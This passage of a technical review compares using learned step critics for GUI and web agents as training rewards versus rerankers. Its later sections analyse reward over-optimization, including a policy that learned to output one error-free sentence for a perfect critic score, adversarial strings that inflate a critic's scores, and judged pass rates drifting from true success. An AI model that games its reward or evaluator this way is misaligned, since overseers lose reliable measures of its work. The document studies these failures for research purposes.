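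The argument holds for random errors, which cancel out over many updates, but not for systematic ones. If the critic always gives the highest score to the sponsored product at the top of the results, training on more pages only makes the policy more likely to choose it.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks. The two critics differ in strictness, but strictness has little effect on GRPO, which subtracts the candidates' average score. It doesn't affect reranking either, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. A strict and a lenient yes-or-no critic would differ mainly in how many ties they produce. To test the claim, an experiment would have to use the same critic for both reranking and reward, and then make it worse at ranking actions. He and colleagues trained with their critics but did not use them to choose actions in the browser.

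## Studies that put one critic to both uses

Among the browser studies, He and colleagues only trained with their critic, and Kim and colleagues only reranked with theirs, although their title includes "Reinforcing Web Agents". Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *GUI-Shepherd*, where they built one step critic for phone agents and tested it in both training and reranking with the same policy. Training with the critic's scores improved results more on complete phone tasks, while reranking improved them more on single steps.

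### GUI-Shepherd on complete phone tasks

The critic learned from 52,000 phone interactions. Half came from agents working in AndroidWorld, and half from AndroidControl, a large collection of recorded phone tasks. Human annotators judged whether each action helped with the task, and GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each judgment. The critic and the policy both started as UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The critic receives the instruction, the current screenshot and a proposed action, writes its reasoning and answers "True" or "False".

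For reranking, the policy sampled three actions at each step, and the phone executed the one with the highest score for "True". In PPO training, each step received a reward based on the critic's answer, plus a reward for writing commands in the correct format. The reward didn't include a check of whether the agent had completed the task.

Chen and colleagues also trained the policy without the critic in two ways. One used PPO with a single reward at the end of each attempt, based on AndroidWorld's rules. The other used ARPO, an existing method that applies GRPO to outcome rewards. These are the results on AndroidWorld, with the rates converted to tasks:

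| Agent | Success rate | Tasks completed, of 116 |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 32.8% | 38 |
| Trained with ARPO, outcome reward | 37.0% | 43 |
| Trained with PPO, outcome reward | 37.0% | 43 |
| Not trained, critic reranks three actions | 37.9% | 44 |
| Trained with PPO, critic's step rewards | 40.5% | 47 |

Training with the critic solved three more tasks than reranking with it. If the two results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that difference is about −10 to 15 percentage points. The gains over the plain agent are also not clearly different from zero, with intervals of about −5 to 20 points for training and −7 to 17 for reranking.

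Every rate in the table matches a whole number of tasks, which suggests that each agent attempted the benchmark once. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs. In a separate experiment on label quality, reranking with a critic trained on human labels completed 42 tasks instead of 44, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A study would need about 5,500 attempts per agent, or 48 passes through the benchmark, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.6 points. Comparing the agents task by task would reduce that number, but one pass would still be too few.

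### How much of the gain comes from the critic

The agent trained on the outcome reward alone completed five more tasks than the plain agent, and training it on the critic's scores instead added four more. So more than half of the gain from training came without a step critic. This is consistent with the phone and desktop studies in the previous section.

Even the four-task difference may not come from the reward. Chen and colleagues started PPO's second network, which predicts future rewards, from the critic's weights. A good starting point can improve training by itself, because the network's early predictions are less noisy. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the outcome-reward run used the same starting weights. If so, the critic helped that run too, and it contributed more than four tasks to training in total. Otherwise, the four-task difference combines the effects of a better reward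 and a better starting point.

Step inflation is also possible. Chen and colleagues capped attempts at 15 steps during training but don't report how long the attempts became.

The critic's training data may also overlap with the test. Half of it came from AndroidWorld, where the critic later reranked actions. PPO also trained the policy in AndroidWorld, and the paper doesn't state whether the training tasks differed from the 116 test tasks. If they were the same, both trained agents had an advantage over the reranked agent, whose policy had no such training.

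Some of the gain from reranking may come from sampling several actions rather than from the critic. Chen and colleagues tested this only on AndroidControl's single steps, where they had the policy rank its own three samples by its own probabilities. This raised the share of steps with the right type of action from 77.4% to 80.8%, and ranking three samples with GUI-Shepherd raised it to 81.1%. The critic therefore accounted for 0.3 of the 3.7 points gained. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' description of the policy's own ranking as a minor improvement and the critic's as substantially larger. They did not run this control on AndroidWorld, so some or most of the six tasks gained there may also come from sampling.

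Two other teams each tested GUI-Critic-R1 in one of these uses. Hao and colleagues used it as a reward for their phone agent, and it added little. Fan and colleagues used it as a reranker, and it clearly helped only the weakest policy.

### The opposite order on single steps

AndroidControl tests whether an agent predicts the recorded action on one screen. The harder version gives the agent only the overall goal, and the easier version adds an instruction for the current step. A type match means the agent chose the right kind of action, such as a click or a scroll, and an exact match also requires the right place and text. Training here used GRPO on recorded screens, with the critic scoring several candidates for the same step. The reranker chose among five candidates.

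| Agent | Goal only, type match | Goal only, exact match | Step instruction, type match | Step instruction, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 77.4% | 62.3% | 95.3% | 87.0% |
| Trained with the critic's rewards | 79.6% | 64.5% | 95.9% | 87.6% |
| Critic reranks five actions | 81.7% | 65.8% | 95.4% | 87.0% |

Chen and colleagues highlight the first column, where reranking gained 4.3 points and training gained 2.2. On exact matches, which are closer to what a working agent needs, reranking gained 3.5 points and training 2.2. With step instructions, the order flipped again, with training gaining 0.6 points on both measures and reranking almost nothing, probably because the policy was already right so often that its samples rarely disagreed.

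A better critic would hardly have improved the training result. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues replaced the critic with a rule that compared the action's type and any typed text with the recorded answer. Type match on the validation data rose from 77.5% to 79.6% with the rule and to 79.3% with the critic. Even a reward based on the recorded answers added only about two points, so the training set-up, rather than the critic, limited the gain.

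This may explain why the order was different on AndroidWorld. There, the policy trained by attempting whole tasks in a running phone environment, and practice with an outcome reward had already raised the score by five tasks. On AndroidControl, the policy trained on recorded screens and never saw what its actions led to. Training may have done better than search on AndroidWorld because of the practice, with little of the difference due to the critic. The samples are small, so the difference could also be due to chance.

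### One learned reward for maths and medical questions

A few studies of reasoning models make the same kind of comparison, but those models can safely make sixteen complete attempts and submit one, which a web agent cannot.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) used one learned reward for both training and reranking. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, which in this study were worked solutions to school maths problems, medical exam questions and questions from a wide range of subjects.

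A classifier learns to distinguish good solutions from bad ones. The good set contains the expert solutions and those of the policy's own solutions that reach the expert's answer. The bad set contains the policy's other solutions and copies of expert solutions with deliberate errors. For each token, the classifier estimates the probability D that it belongs to a good solution, and the reward is

r = log D − log(1 − D)

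A token with D = 0.5 gets a reward of zero, and one with D = 0.9 gets about 2.2. GRPO then trains the policy on the average reward of each solution, and the classifier continues to train on the policy's new solutions.

Fanconi and colleagues tried three versions of the reward, in which the classifier scored only the last token, every fifteenth token or every token. After training, the policy wrote 16 answers to each test question, and the same reward picked one. The table averages their published results over three models and three sets of questions.

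| Training | Accuracy with one answer | Accuracy when the reward picks from 16 | Gain from reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert solutions | 63.9% | | |
| Learned reward, last token | 68.6% | 71.1% | 2.4 |
| Learned reward, every 15th token | 65.2% | 69.5% | 4.3 |
| Learned reward, every token | 60.0% | 64.5% | 4.5 |
| Outcome reward that checks the answer | 71.9% | | |

Reranking still helped after training in 26 of the 27 combinations of model, question set and reward version. The gains were smallest for the last-token version, which trained the best policy. Reranking removed about 8% of the errors left after training with that version, compared with 12% and 11% for the other two, because training had already corrected some of the errors that reranking with the same reward could fix.

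These gains overstate the reward's contribution because they are measured against a random pick from the same 16 answers. In a separate test, Fanconi and colleagues compared the reward with a majority vote on answers from the imitation-trained models. The reward did better when there were few answers to choose from, and voting improved as the number grew. Weighting the votes by reward did best overall.

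Training on the true outcome reward beat training on every version of the learned reward for all nine pairs of model and question set. On average, a single answer from the outcome-trained policy was slightly more accurate than the answer the best learned reward picked from 16 candidates. So where outcomes can be checked reliably, as on WebArena's self-hosted sites, the outcome reward is a strong alternative to a learned critic for training.

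The study also shows that a critic's ability to rank answers is a poor guide to its value in training. For the Qwen2.5 model on the school maths problems, all three versions of the reward scored a randomly drawn right answer above a randomly drawn wrong one 70% to 71% of the time. Yet the trained policies' accuracy was 85.8% with the last-token version, 78.8% with every fifteenth token and 38.4% with every token, compared with 70.1% for imitation alone. Using the every-token reward to pick from 16 answers raised the 38.4% to 55.7%, the largest reranking gain in the study but still well below the policy trained by imitation.

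This weakens an argument in the Web-Shepherd paper, where Kim and colleagues justify testing their critic by reranking partly on the grounds that best-of-N is a practical proxy for how well a reward model can guide a policy. In the maths experiment, reranking results alone would have given no reason to expect the every-token reward to ruin training.

### Med-REFL: a critic that selects training examples

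Yang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Med-REFL*, report that their reward models were useful at inference but not in training. Their system teaches models to correct their own reasoning on medical exam questions. For each question, a model explores a tree of reasoning steps. Since the right answer is known, each step gets a value from the paths that pass through it:

value = (paths ending in the right answer − paths ending in a wrong one) / all paths

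A step with six right and two wrong paths gets a value of 0.5. Yang and colleagues use these values to build pairs of good and bad reasoning. They then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward, to train the policy to prefer the good reasoning.

They also trained reward models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to predict the quality of steps. Using these models to pick the best of several answers improved accuracy, but using them to select the DPO pairs never beat selecting the pairs by the tree values.

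The comparison used a stronger baseline in training than at inference. In training, the critic was compared with values computed from known answers, the same values it had learned to imitate. At inference, the right answer is unknown, so the critic was compared only with the unassisted policy. The result therefore shows that an approximation of a good label is no better than the label itself. The same would apply to a web critic wherever a reliable rule can check success.

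In another experiment, Yang and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter scoring model to select pairs from randomly sampled solutions. Training on these pairs raised one model's accuracy from 59.9% to 62.2% and another's from 69.6% to 70.0%. The full method reached 65.7% and 73.7%, but it also used different solutions, more pairs and examples of self-correction. These results suggest that critic-selected data can help a little, at least for the first model. However, selecting examples once is a much weaker use of a critic than scoring every attempt in reinforcement learning, so Med-REFL provides little evidence about step rewards for agents.

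### What a fair comparison needs

GUI-Shepherd uses a suitable critic and policy for a fair comparison but doesn't test most of the combinations the comparison needs. The table shows how many of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks each tested combination completed.

| Policy | One action per step | Several samples, ranked without the critic | Several samples, ranked by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38 | not tested | 44 |
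| Trained on the outcome reward | 43 | not tested | not tested |
| Trained on the critic's rewards | 47 | not tested | not tested |

The bottom right cell would show whether the gains from reranking and training add together. A policy with both might complete about 53 tasks if they fix different mistakes, but would stay near 47 if they fix the same ones. The results of Fanconi and colleagues suggest an outcome in between, with reranking still helping a trained policy, but less than it helps an untrained one.

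The study also didn't test the policy trained on the outcome reward with the critic at inference. If the critic helped that policy complete six more tasks, the total would be 49, compared with 47 for the policy trained on the critic's scores. The results don't rule out that the critic is best used at inference, with a plain outcome reward for training.

The middle column is the control for sampling, as the outcome-reward row is the control for training.

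#### Matched computation

At each step, a reranking agent with three candidates produces three proposals and three critic responses, whereas the plain agent produces one proposal. A fair baseline would use the same amount of compute in another way, such as on a stronger policy or on the extra steps that Koh and colleagues allowed one of their agents without search. Training uses compute for the practice attempts, the critic's scores for them and the updates to the policy's weights. A comparison also has to include the number of tasks the trained agent will later perform, since the training compute is spread over them.

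#### Held-out websites

The test should use websites that neither the critic nor the policy has seen. Kim and colleagues' reranking test comes close, because they trained Web-Shepherd on public websites from the Mind2Web collection and tested it on WebArena's self-hosted ones. The GUI-Shepherd study doesn't meet this condition, because half of GUI-Shepherd's data came from AndroidWorld.

On an unfamiliar site, either use of the critic could perform worse than the other. A reranking agent depends on the critic's judgment of pages the critic was not trained on. A trained agent runs without the critic, but its policy may have learned habits that fit only the training sites, such as expecting filters on the left. Tests on familiar sites don't reveal either problem.

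#### Repeated runs and a worse critic

Reinforcement learning results vary from run to run, so one training run per reward isn't enough. In Wan and colleagues' experiments with SeekJudge, repeated runs of the same set-up varied by about two points, which is most of the difference in score between GUI-Shepherd's two uses.

A fair comparison should also vary the critic's quality, to test He and colleagues' claim that training tolerates a noisy critic better. Chen and colleagues ran the reranking half of this test. They trained three critics on labels of different quality and let each one rerank actions on AndroidWorld:

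| Source of the labels | Critic's accuracy on held-out steps | Tasks completed, of 116 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 86.3% | 39 |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 89.7% | 40 |
| Human annotators | 94.9% | 42 |

The plain agent completed 38 tasks, one fewer than with the weakest critic and four fewer than with the best. The trend is in the expected direction, but each difference is within sampling error. Training a policy on each of the three critics' rewards would complete the test. If He and colleagues are right, the trained policies should differ less than the reranked agents.

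### Cost per task and cost of training

If both uses give the same gain, the one-off cost of training pays off after this number of tasks:

break-even number = cost of training / extra cost of reranking per task

Both uses need the critic, so the work of building it does not affect the comparison between them. That work matters only when either use is compared with outcome rewards or voting, which do not need labels for single steps.

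Med-REFL provides a rough training cost. Yang and colleagues needed about 83 GPU hours to generate data and 12 to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which comes to $190 at their price of $2 per hour. Reinforcement learning for a web agent would cost more, since the agent has to practise in a browser and read long pages or screenshots, so the table also shows a training run at ten times that cost. The reranking cost is calculated from Fan and colleagues' prices for scoring the candidates on 1,000 steps, assuming 20 steps per task. The last row uses Kim and colleagues' estimate for tree search with GPT-4o.

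| Method used on every task | Cost per task | Tasks to repay $190 of training | Tasks to repay $1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking with Bel's critic | $0.017 | about 11,400 | about 114,000 |
| Reranking with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as critic | $0.70 | about 270 | about 2,700 |
| Tree search with GPT-4o | $17 | about 11 | about 110 |

The reranking rows include only the cost of running the critic. Sampling the additional candidates adds to the cost per task, so training would pay off sooner than those rows show. The tree-search row includes the full cost at 2025 prices, including what a plain agent would cost.

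The number of tasks at which reranking stops being cheaper than reinforcement learning varies by a factor of about 40 with the choice of critic. Reranking stays cheaper for thousands of tasks with a cheap critic, but for at most a few hundred when the critic is a large model.

GUI-Shepherd's set-up leads to a similar result when counted in model calls. Each training round collected eight attempts of up to 15 steps, which takes at most 120 proposals and 120 critic responses. Chen and colleagues don't report the number of rounds, but a hundred would take up to 24,000 calls. Reranking three candidates at each step of a 15-step task takes 75 more calls than running the plain agent, so the extra calls would reach 24,000 after 320 tasks. This count understates the compute used in training because it leaves out the updates to the policy's weights and the eight phone emulators that had to run throughout.

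Search at inference time also makes the user wait for extra proposals and critic responses at every step, whereas the trained agent responds as quickly as the original one. But the developer has to pay for training again whenever they replace the underlying model, because what the old policy learned doesn't carry over to the new one.

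## How strongly each use selects for the critic's mistakes

Reranking and training both make highly scored actions more common, including actions that score highly only because the critic is wrong. Optimization pressure is how far a method moves the agent's behaviour towards actions the critic scores highly. In reranking, the number of samples limits this pressure at each step. Training has no built-in limit, so the pressure depends on how the developer sets up the run.

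### The limit on reranking

Suppose the policy proposes an action with probability p, and the agent draws N independent samples. The agent can execute the action only if at least one sample contains it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. That probability is at most Np, so reranking can't make any action more than N times as likely, however highly the critic scores it.

KL divergence measures the change in the whole distribution of actions. If the policy gives action a the probability p(a), and the reranking agent executes it with probability q(a), then

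KL = sum over actions of q(a) × ln[q(a)/p(a)]

The result is zero if nothing changes, and its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural.

The largest value that reranking can produce follows from ranks. Assume that the critic gives every action a different score, and let u be the share of the policy's proposals that score below a given action. Without reranking, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The best of N samples ranks below u only if all N samples do, which has probability u^N, so reranking multiplies the probability of an action at rank u by N × u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the actions that the agent executes:

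KL = ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/N for the best of N samples. Real pages offer a limited number of distinct actions, which makes the divergence smaller, so the formula gives an upper limit.

| Samples per step | Largest increase in an action's probability | Largest KL divergence per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 times | 0.43 nats |
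| 5 | 5 times | 0.81 nats |
| 8 | 8 times | 1.20 nats |
| 20 | 20 times | 2.05 nats |

The last row applies to Web-Shepherd's live test because Kim and colleagues picked the critic's five candidates from 20 samples. But they kept only the most frequent proposals, so a rare bad action had little chance of reaching the critic.

The limits compare reranking with an agent that samples its actions. An agent that always takes its most probable action never executes a rare one, so for that agent, drawing extra samples introduces a risk.

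#### Limits add up over steps

The KL divergence of a whole attempt is the sum of the average divergences at its steps. The website adds nothing to this sum, because it responds to a given click in the same way whether or not a critic chose it. With five samples at each of ten steps, the limit is therefore 10 × 0.81 = 8.1 nats, the same as for choosing the best of about 8,900 complete attempts. A particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 5^10 (almost ten million) times as likely.

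Few agents will come near these limits. A step adds no selection when all the samples agree, which happened on half of Qwen3-VL-8B's steps in Bel's live AndroidWorld runs. But although reranking selects only weakly at a single step, over a long task it can move the agent far from what the policy would have done.

### A bad action that the critic overrates

Suppose the policy clicks a sponsored product 2% of the time at some step of the backpack task. The click is a mistake, but the critic gives it a score of 1 and every other action 0. With five samples, the agent executes the bad click whenever it appears among them, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%.

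For training, the result depends on the objective. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the standard one:

average score − λ × KL divergence from the original policy

The penalty weight λ sets how much the policy pays for moving away from its original behaviour. The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use as an idealized version of reinforcement learning. It multiplies each action's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the sponsored click this gives

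q = 0.02 × e^(1/λ) / (0.02 × e^(1/λ) + 0.98)

The last column of the table assumes that the same situation arises independently at each of ten steps.

| Method | Bad click at one step | KL divergence at that step | Bad click at least once in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 2.0% | 0 | 18% |
| Reranking, 5 samples | 9.6% | 0.08 | 64% |
| Reranking, 8 samples | 14.9% | 0.18 | 80% |
| Training, λ = 1 | 5.3% | 0.02 | 42% |
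| Training, λ = 0.5 | 13.1% | 0.14 | 75% |
| Training, λ = 0.25 | 52.7% | 1.38 | 99.9% |
| Training, λ = 0.1 | 99.8% | 3.89 | 100% |

An agent trained with a penalty weight of 1 executes the bad click less often than one that reranks five samples, but an agent trained with a weight of 0.1 executes it almost every time. The rates for training and reranking are equal at a weight of about 0.61. Whether training selects for the critic's mistakes more strongly than reranking therefore depends on the penalty weight.

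Strong selection is easier to reach in training than in reranking, though. Reranking would need about 300 samples per step to execute the bad click 99.8% of the time, and the developer pays for those samples on every task. To get the same pressure from training, the developer only has to lower the penalty coefficient or, if there is no penalty, train for longer. Real runs seldom reach the optimum of their objective, so the pressure also depends on the number of updates and the learning rate.

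The size of the critic's mistake affects training but not reranking, which uses only the order of the scores. In reranking, the agent executes the bad click 9.6% of the time whether its score leads by 0.1 or by 1. Training on a lead of 0.1 with λ = 0.1 gives the same 5.3% as training on a lead of 1 with λ = 1. A critic that is often slightly wrong therefore does more damage in reranking, and one that is rarely but badly wrong does more damage in training with a low penalty.

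The same arithmetic applies to good actions. If the 2% action were the right one, reranking five samples would miss it nine times out of ten, while training with λ = 0.1 would make the policy almost certain to take it. Reranking can only choose among the policy's samples, which limits both the harm from the critic's mistakes and the gain from its correct judgments.

Using the same critic for both the training reward and search compounds the error. After training with λ = 1, the policy proposes the bad click 5.3% of the time, and reranking five of its samples with the same critic selects that click 23.7% of the time.

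### The point at which true quality falls

As optimization pressure increases, the critic's score keeps rising, but true success may stall and then fall, which is called over-optimization or reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of this effect. Its experiments used language models that answer text instructions, so each attempt was a single response, which the critic scored as a whole.

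Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality, because human judges would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against the small models, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the large one.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the true score followed these curves:

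best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how much the true score gains at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization reduces that gain. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak for best-of-N at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula doesn't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

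Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data with up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats).

With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-N curve peaks at 4 nats and returns to zero at 16. Reranking five samples at one step moves the policy at most 0.81 nats, well below the peak, but ten such steps could move it 8.1 nats, past the peak. Nobody has measured whether the curve holds for a chain of reranked clicks by a web agent.

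#### Comparing the two methods

The KL figures for best-of-N reranking and reinforcement learning can't be compared directly. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N both to improve the answers and to over-optimize them. Part of the divergence comes from changes unrelated to the reward, such as different wording. Without a penalty, the divergence also grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. A trained policy at 4 nats may therefore be further from over-optimization than a best-of-N policy at 4 nats.

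Gao and colleagues also suggest comparing the two methods by the reward model's score. At a given score, the two methods' true quality was much more similar. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the reward model's score and the true score, but it reached a higher peak of true quality than best-of-N. This counts against the view that selection at inference time gives larger gains. However, a developer can get the higher peak only by stopping training at the right moment, and finding that moment requires a measure of true success.

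In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. The true score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings, but it fits the 2% example, where the penalty weight changes how far the policy moves but not the critic's mistake.

Larger reward models were harder to over-optimize, but the size of the policy mattered little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

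#### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Simple noise in the critic doesn't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose a critic's score equals the true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. When selection raises the score, true quality rises by the share

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of the noise)

If both variances are equal, half of each gain in score is real and half is luck, but true quality never falls in this case. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better from training answers where this is true, then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

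Random errors in a web agent's critic waste some of the effort of reranking or training, but a critic that misjudges one unfamiliar kind of click can make the agent worse than it was without the critic.

#### Later work on best-of-N

Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a critic can support for a given amount of training data. They trained critics with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each of 128 test prompts, they used the critic to pick the best of N responses, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true score at any N.

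This peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The relationship explained 95% to 99% of the variation in every setting, including one where a third of the labels differed from the noise-free ones. If the gain is proportional to that square root, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

Their theory gives the reason. Treat the possible answers as random draws with a standard deviation of σ in true quality. With a KL budget of K and M comparisons, the average gain can't exceed

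σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, more pressure helps. Once K passes the logarithm, the data can't support any further gain, and more pressure only risks exploiting the critic. For one step with five samples, K is 0.81 and the limit is 1.27σ. A perfect critic choosing among five normally distributed candidates would gain 1.16σ, so the bound is fairly tight.

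Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced best-of-N with the exp(score/λ) formula from the 2% example. They applied the formula to answers from the original policy without training any policy, so this part of the experiment can't show what happens when a policy starts to write answers it would never have written before.

The problem also occurs in some methods without a separate critic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits methods such as DPO, with quality judged by GPT-4.

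### Can reranking test for over-optimization?

Kim and colleagues write that best-of-N lets them assess the risk of over-optimization without reinforcement learning. This is partly true, because a critic that fails under light optimization will probably fail under heavy optimization too. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning also look similar when plotted against the critic's score, so testing a wide enough range of N could give early warning of over-optimization.

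But over-optimization shows up as selection pressure increases, and Kim and colleagues tested only one level of pressure. They always gave the critic five candidates per step, so their results can't show whether more candidates would have raised success further or lowered it. The results at that level were encouraging. Success rose with both policies, and in a sample of 30 successful and 30 failed attempts, Web-Shepherd's score climbed steadily in the successes and stayed fairly flat in the failures. If the agent had been exploiting the critic, some failures should have had high and rising scores.

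Even testing a wide range of N would miss some of the critic's mistakes, because reranking only chooses among actions that the untrained policy already proposes. Suppose the critic overrates an action that the policy takes once in a thousand steps. Five samples would include it on 0.5% of steps, so it would hardly affect the results of a test on 165 short tasks. If the action's score advantage is 1, training with λ = 0.1 would make the agent take it 96% of the time. In the maths experiment by Fanconi and colleagues, reranking likewise gave no sign that the every-token reward would ruin training.

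A better test would run the agent with 5, 50 and 500 samples per step and plot both the critic's average score and true success. If the score rose and success fell, the critic would have failed. The browser would still execute only one action per step, so the extra computation would go to sampling and scoring. Passing would show that the critic tolerates moderate selection pressure, but a developer would need stronger evidence before training on it without a penalty.

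### Judged and true success during training

In their SeekJudge study, Wan and colleagues measured over-optimization directly in desktop agents. They gave every training attempt two verdicts, one from the reward that trained the policy and one from OSWorld's rules. They trained with GRPO for 75 updates, without a KL penalty. The table shows how Qwen3-VL-8B's pass rates changed over the run, in percentage points, averaged over Chrome, LibreOffice Impress and operating-system tasks. The last two columns give the judged pass rate minus the rule-checked one.

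| Training reward | Rise in judged pass rate | Rise in rule-checked pass rate | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge reads a whole trajectory and returns a single pass or fail, so it is not a step critic. At the start it was stricter than the rules, but by the end it was passing many attempts that failed under the rules. The rules confirmed only about a sixth of its apparent progress, compared with about two thirds for SeekJudge.

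SeekJudge's reward includes more than step scores, so the comparison does not isolate their effect. SeekJudge also had an advantage because it had already been fitted to the rules' verdicts.

The rules can also be wrong, so some of SeekJudge's 4.2 points not confirmed by the rules may be real successes. Such errors are unlikely to explain CUAJudge's 25 points, because the rules and a strong model judge gave different results on only about 7% of the attempts that Wan and colleagues checked.

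A small unconfirmed rise does not guarantee good training. OS-Themis had the smallest, 2.9 points, but the policy trained with it completed only 25.6% of the test tasks, compared with 25.1% for CUAJudge, 30.2% for the rules and 31.6% for SeekJudge. Averaged over both policies in the study, test success under CUAJudge and OS-Themis was lower after 75 updates than after 15. The judged pass rate rose steadily, so a developer who watched only that rate would have kept training.

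### Accuracy on a policy that keeps changing

A fixed test measures a critic on actions collected before training, but during training the critic scores whatever the current policy proposes. In the 2% example, suppose the critic is right about every action except the sponsored click. Its verdicts are then right for 98% of actions from the original policy, 90.4% of the actions that a reranking agent with five samples executes, and 0.2% of actions from the policy trained with λ = 0.1. The critic is the same in all three cases, but training has moved the policy to the one action that the critic gets wrong.

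A critic's accuracy can depend heavily on which actions it scores, even when no agent is trained on those scores. Web-Shepherd was less than half as accurate on another team's WebArena steps as on its developers' own. Training an agent would produce a third set of actions, which neither benchmark contains.

Fixed tests have the same weakness for judges of whole trajectories. Wan and colleagues compared the three judges on three fixed benchmarks, and OS-Themis had the lowest F1 score on all of them but the smallest unconfirmed rise during training. On one benchmark, CUAJudge scored 83.8 and SeekJudge 85.1, although their unconfirmed rises were 25.0 and 4.2 points. SeekJudge led CUAJudge more clearly on the other two.

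#### A perfect ranking can still be a poor reward

Razin and colleagues describe another problem, which exists even if the critic ranks every pair of actions correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. If the right click scores 0.501 and the wrong one 0.500, a reranking agent always executes the right one when both are available, but training with λ = 0.1 raises the odds of the right click by only 1%.

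Reward variance is the spread of the critic's scores over the answers that the policy is likely to give. For ordinary policy-gradient training, the time needed for a given improvement is provably at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. A perfectly accurate critic can therefore train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one if its scores vary less. Since the variance depends on the answers that the policy tends to give, the best critic for one policy may be a poor one for another.

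GRPO's scaling within each group enlarges small differences but enlarges the critic's noise equally. Razin and colleagues report that reward variance also mattered in their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters.

#### Step critics that passed fixed tests

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested step critics for mathematics on edited versions of existing solutions, then trained a policy on critic scores. A good critic should ignore rewording and lower its score when an edit introduces an error. Both critics tested on these edits, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, hardly reacted to rewording. The Qwen critic also detected errors well. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.85 on average when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, and by 0.78 when a step contained a false assumption.

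Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. A string of 100 tokens raised the score of the smallest critic, Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 0.24 to 0.95, and it worked almost as well on new problems. The search failed against the Qwen critic. An untrained policy would almost never write such a string, so reranking would not have revealed the small critic's weakness either.

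They then trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from a mathematics competition, using GRPO with only the critic's score as reward. Under the Qwen critic, which had resisted the deliberate attack, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates, while the share of correct answers fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. A solution's score was the lowest score of any of its steps, and that sentence contains no error, so a solution without any mathematics received a perfect score.

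In one of the fixed tests, Tiwari and colleagues had removed the question and left only the solution. The Qwen critic's score fell by just 0.07, which suggests that it mostly checked each step for errors and paid little attention to whether the solution answered the question. A web critic that only flags wrong clicks could have the same weakness, because it would not flag an agent that just scrolls up and down.

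During training with the small Skywork critic, the policy's reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 for the trained policy's reworded solutions. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The fixed tests had found almost no sensitivity to style, but they used the larger Skywork model, so the two results are not directly comparable.

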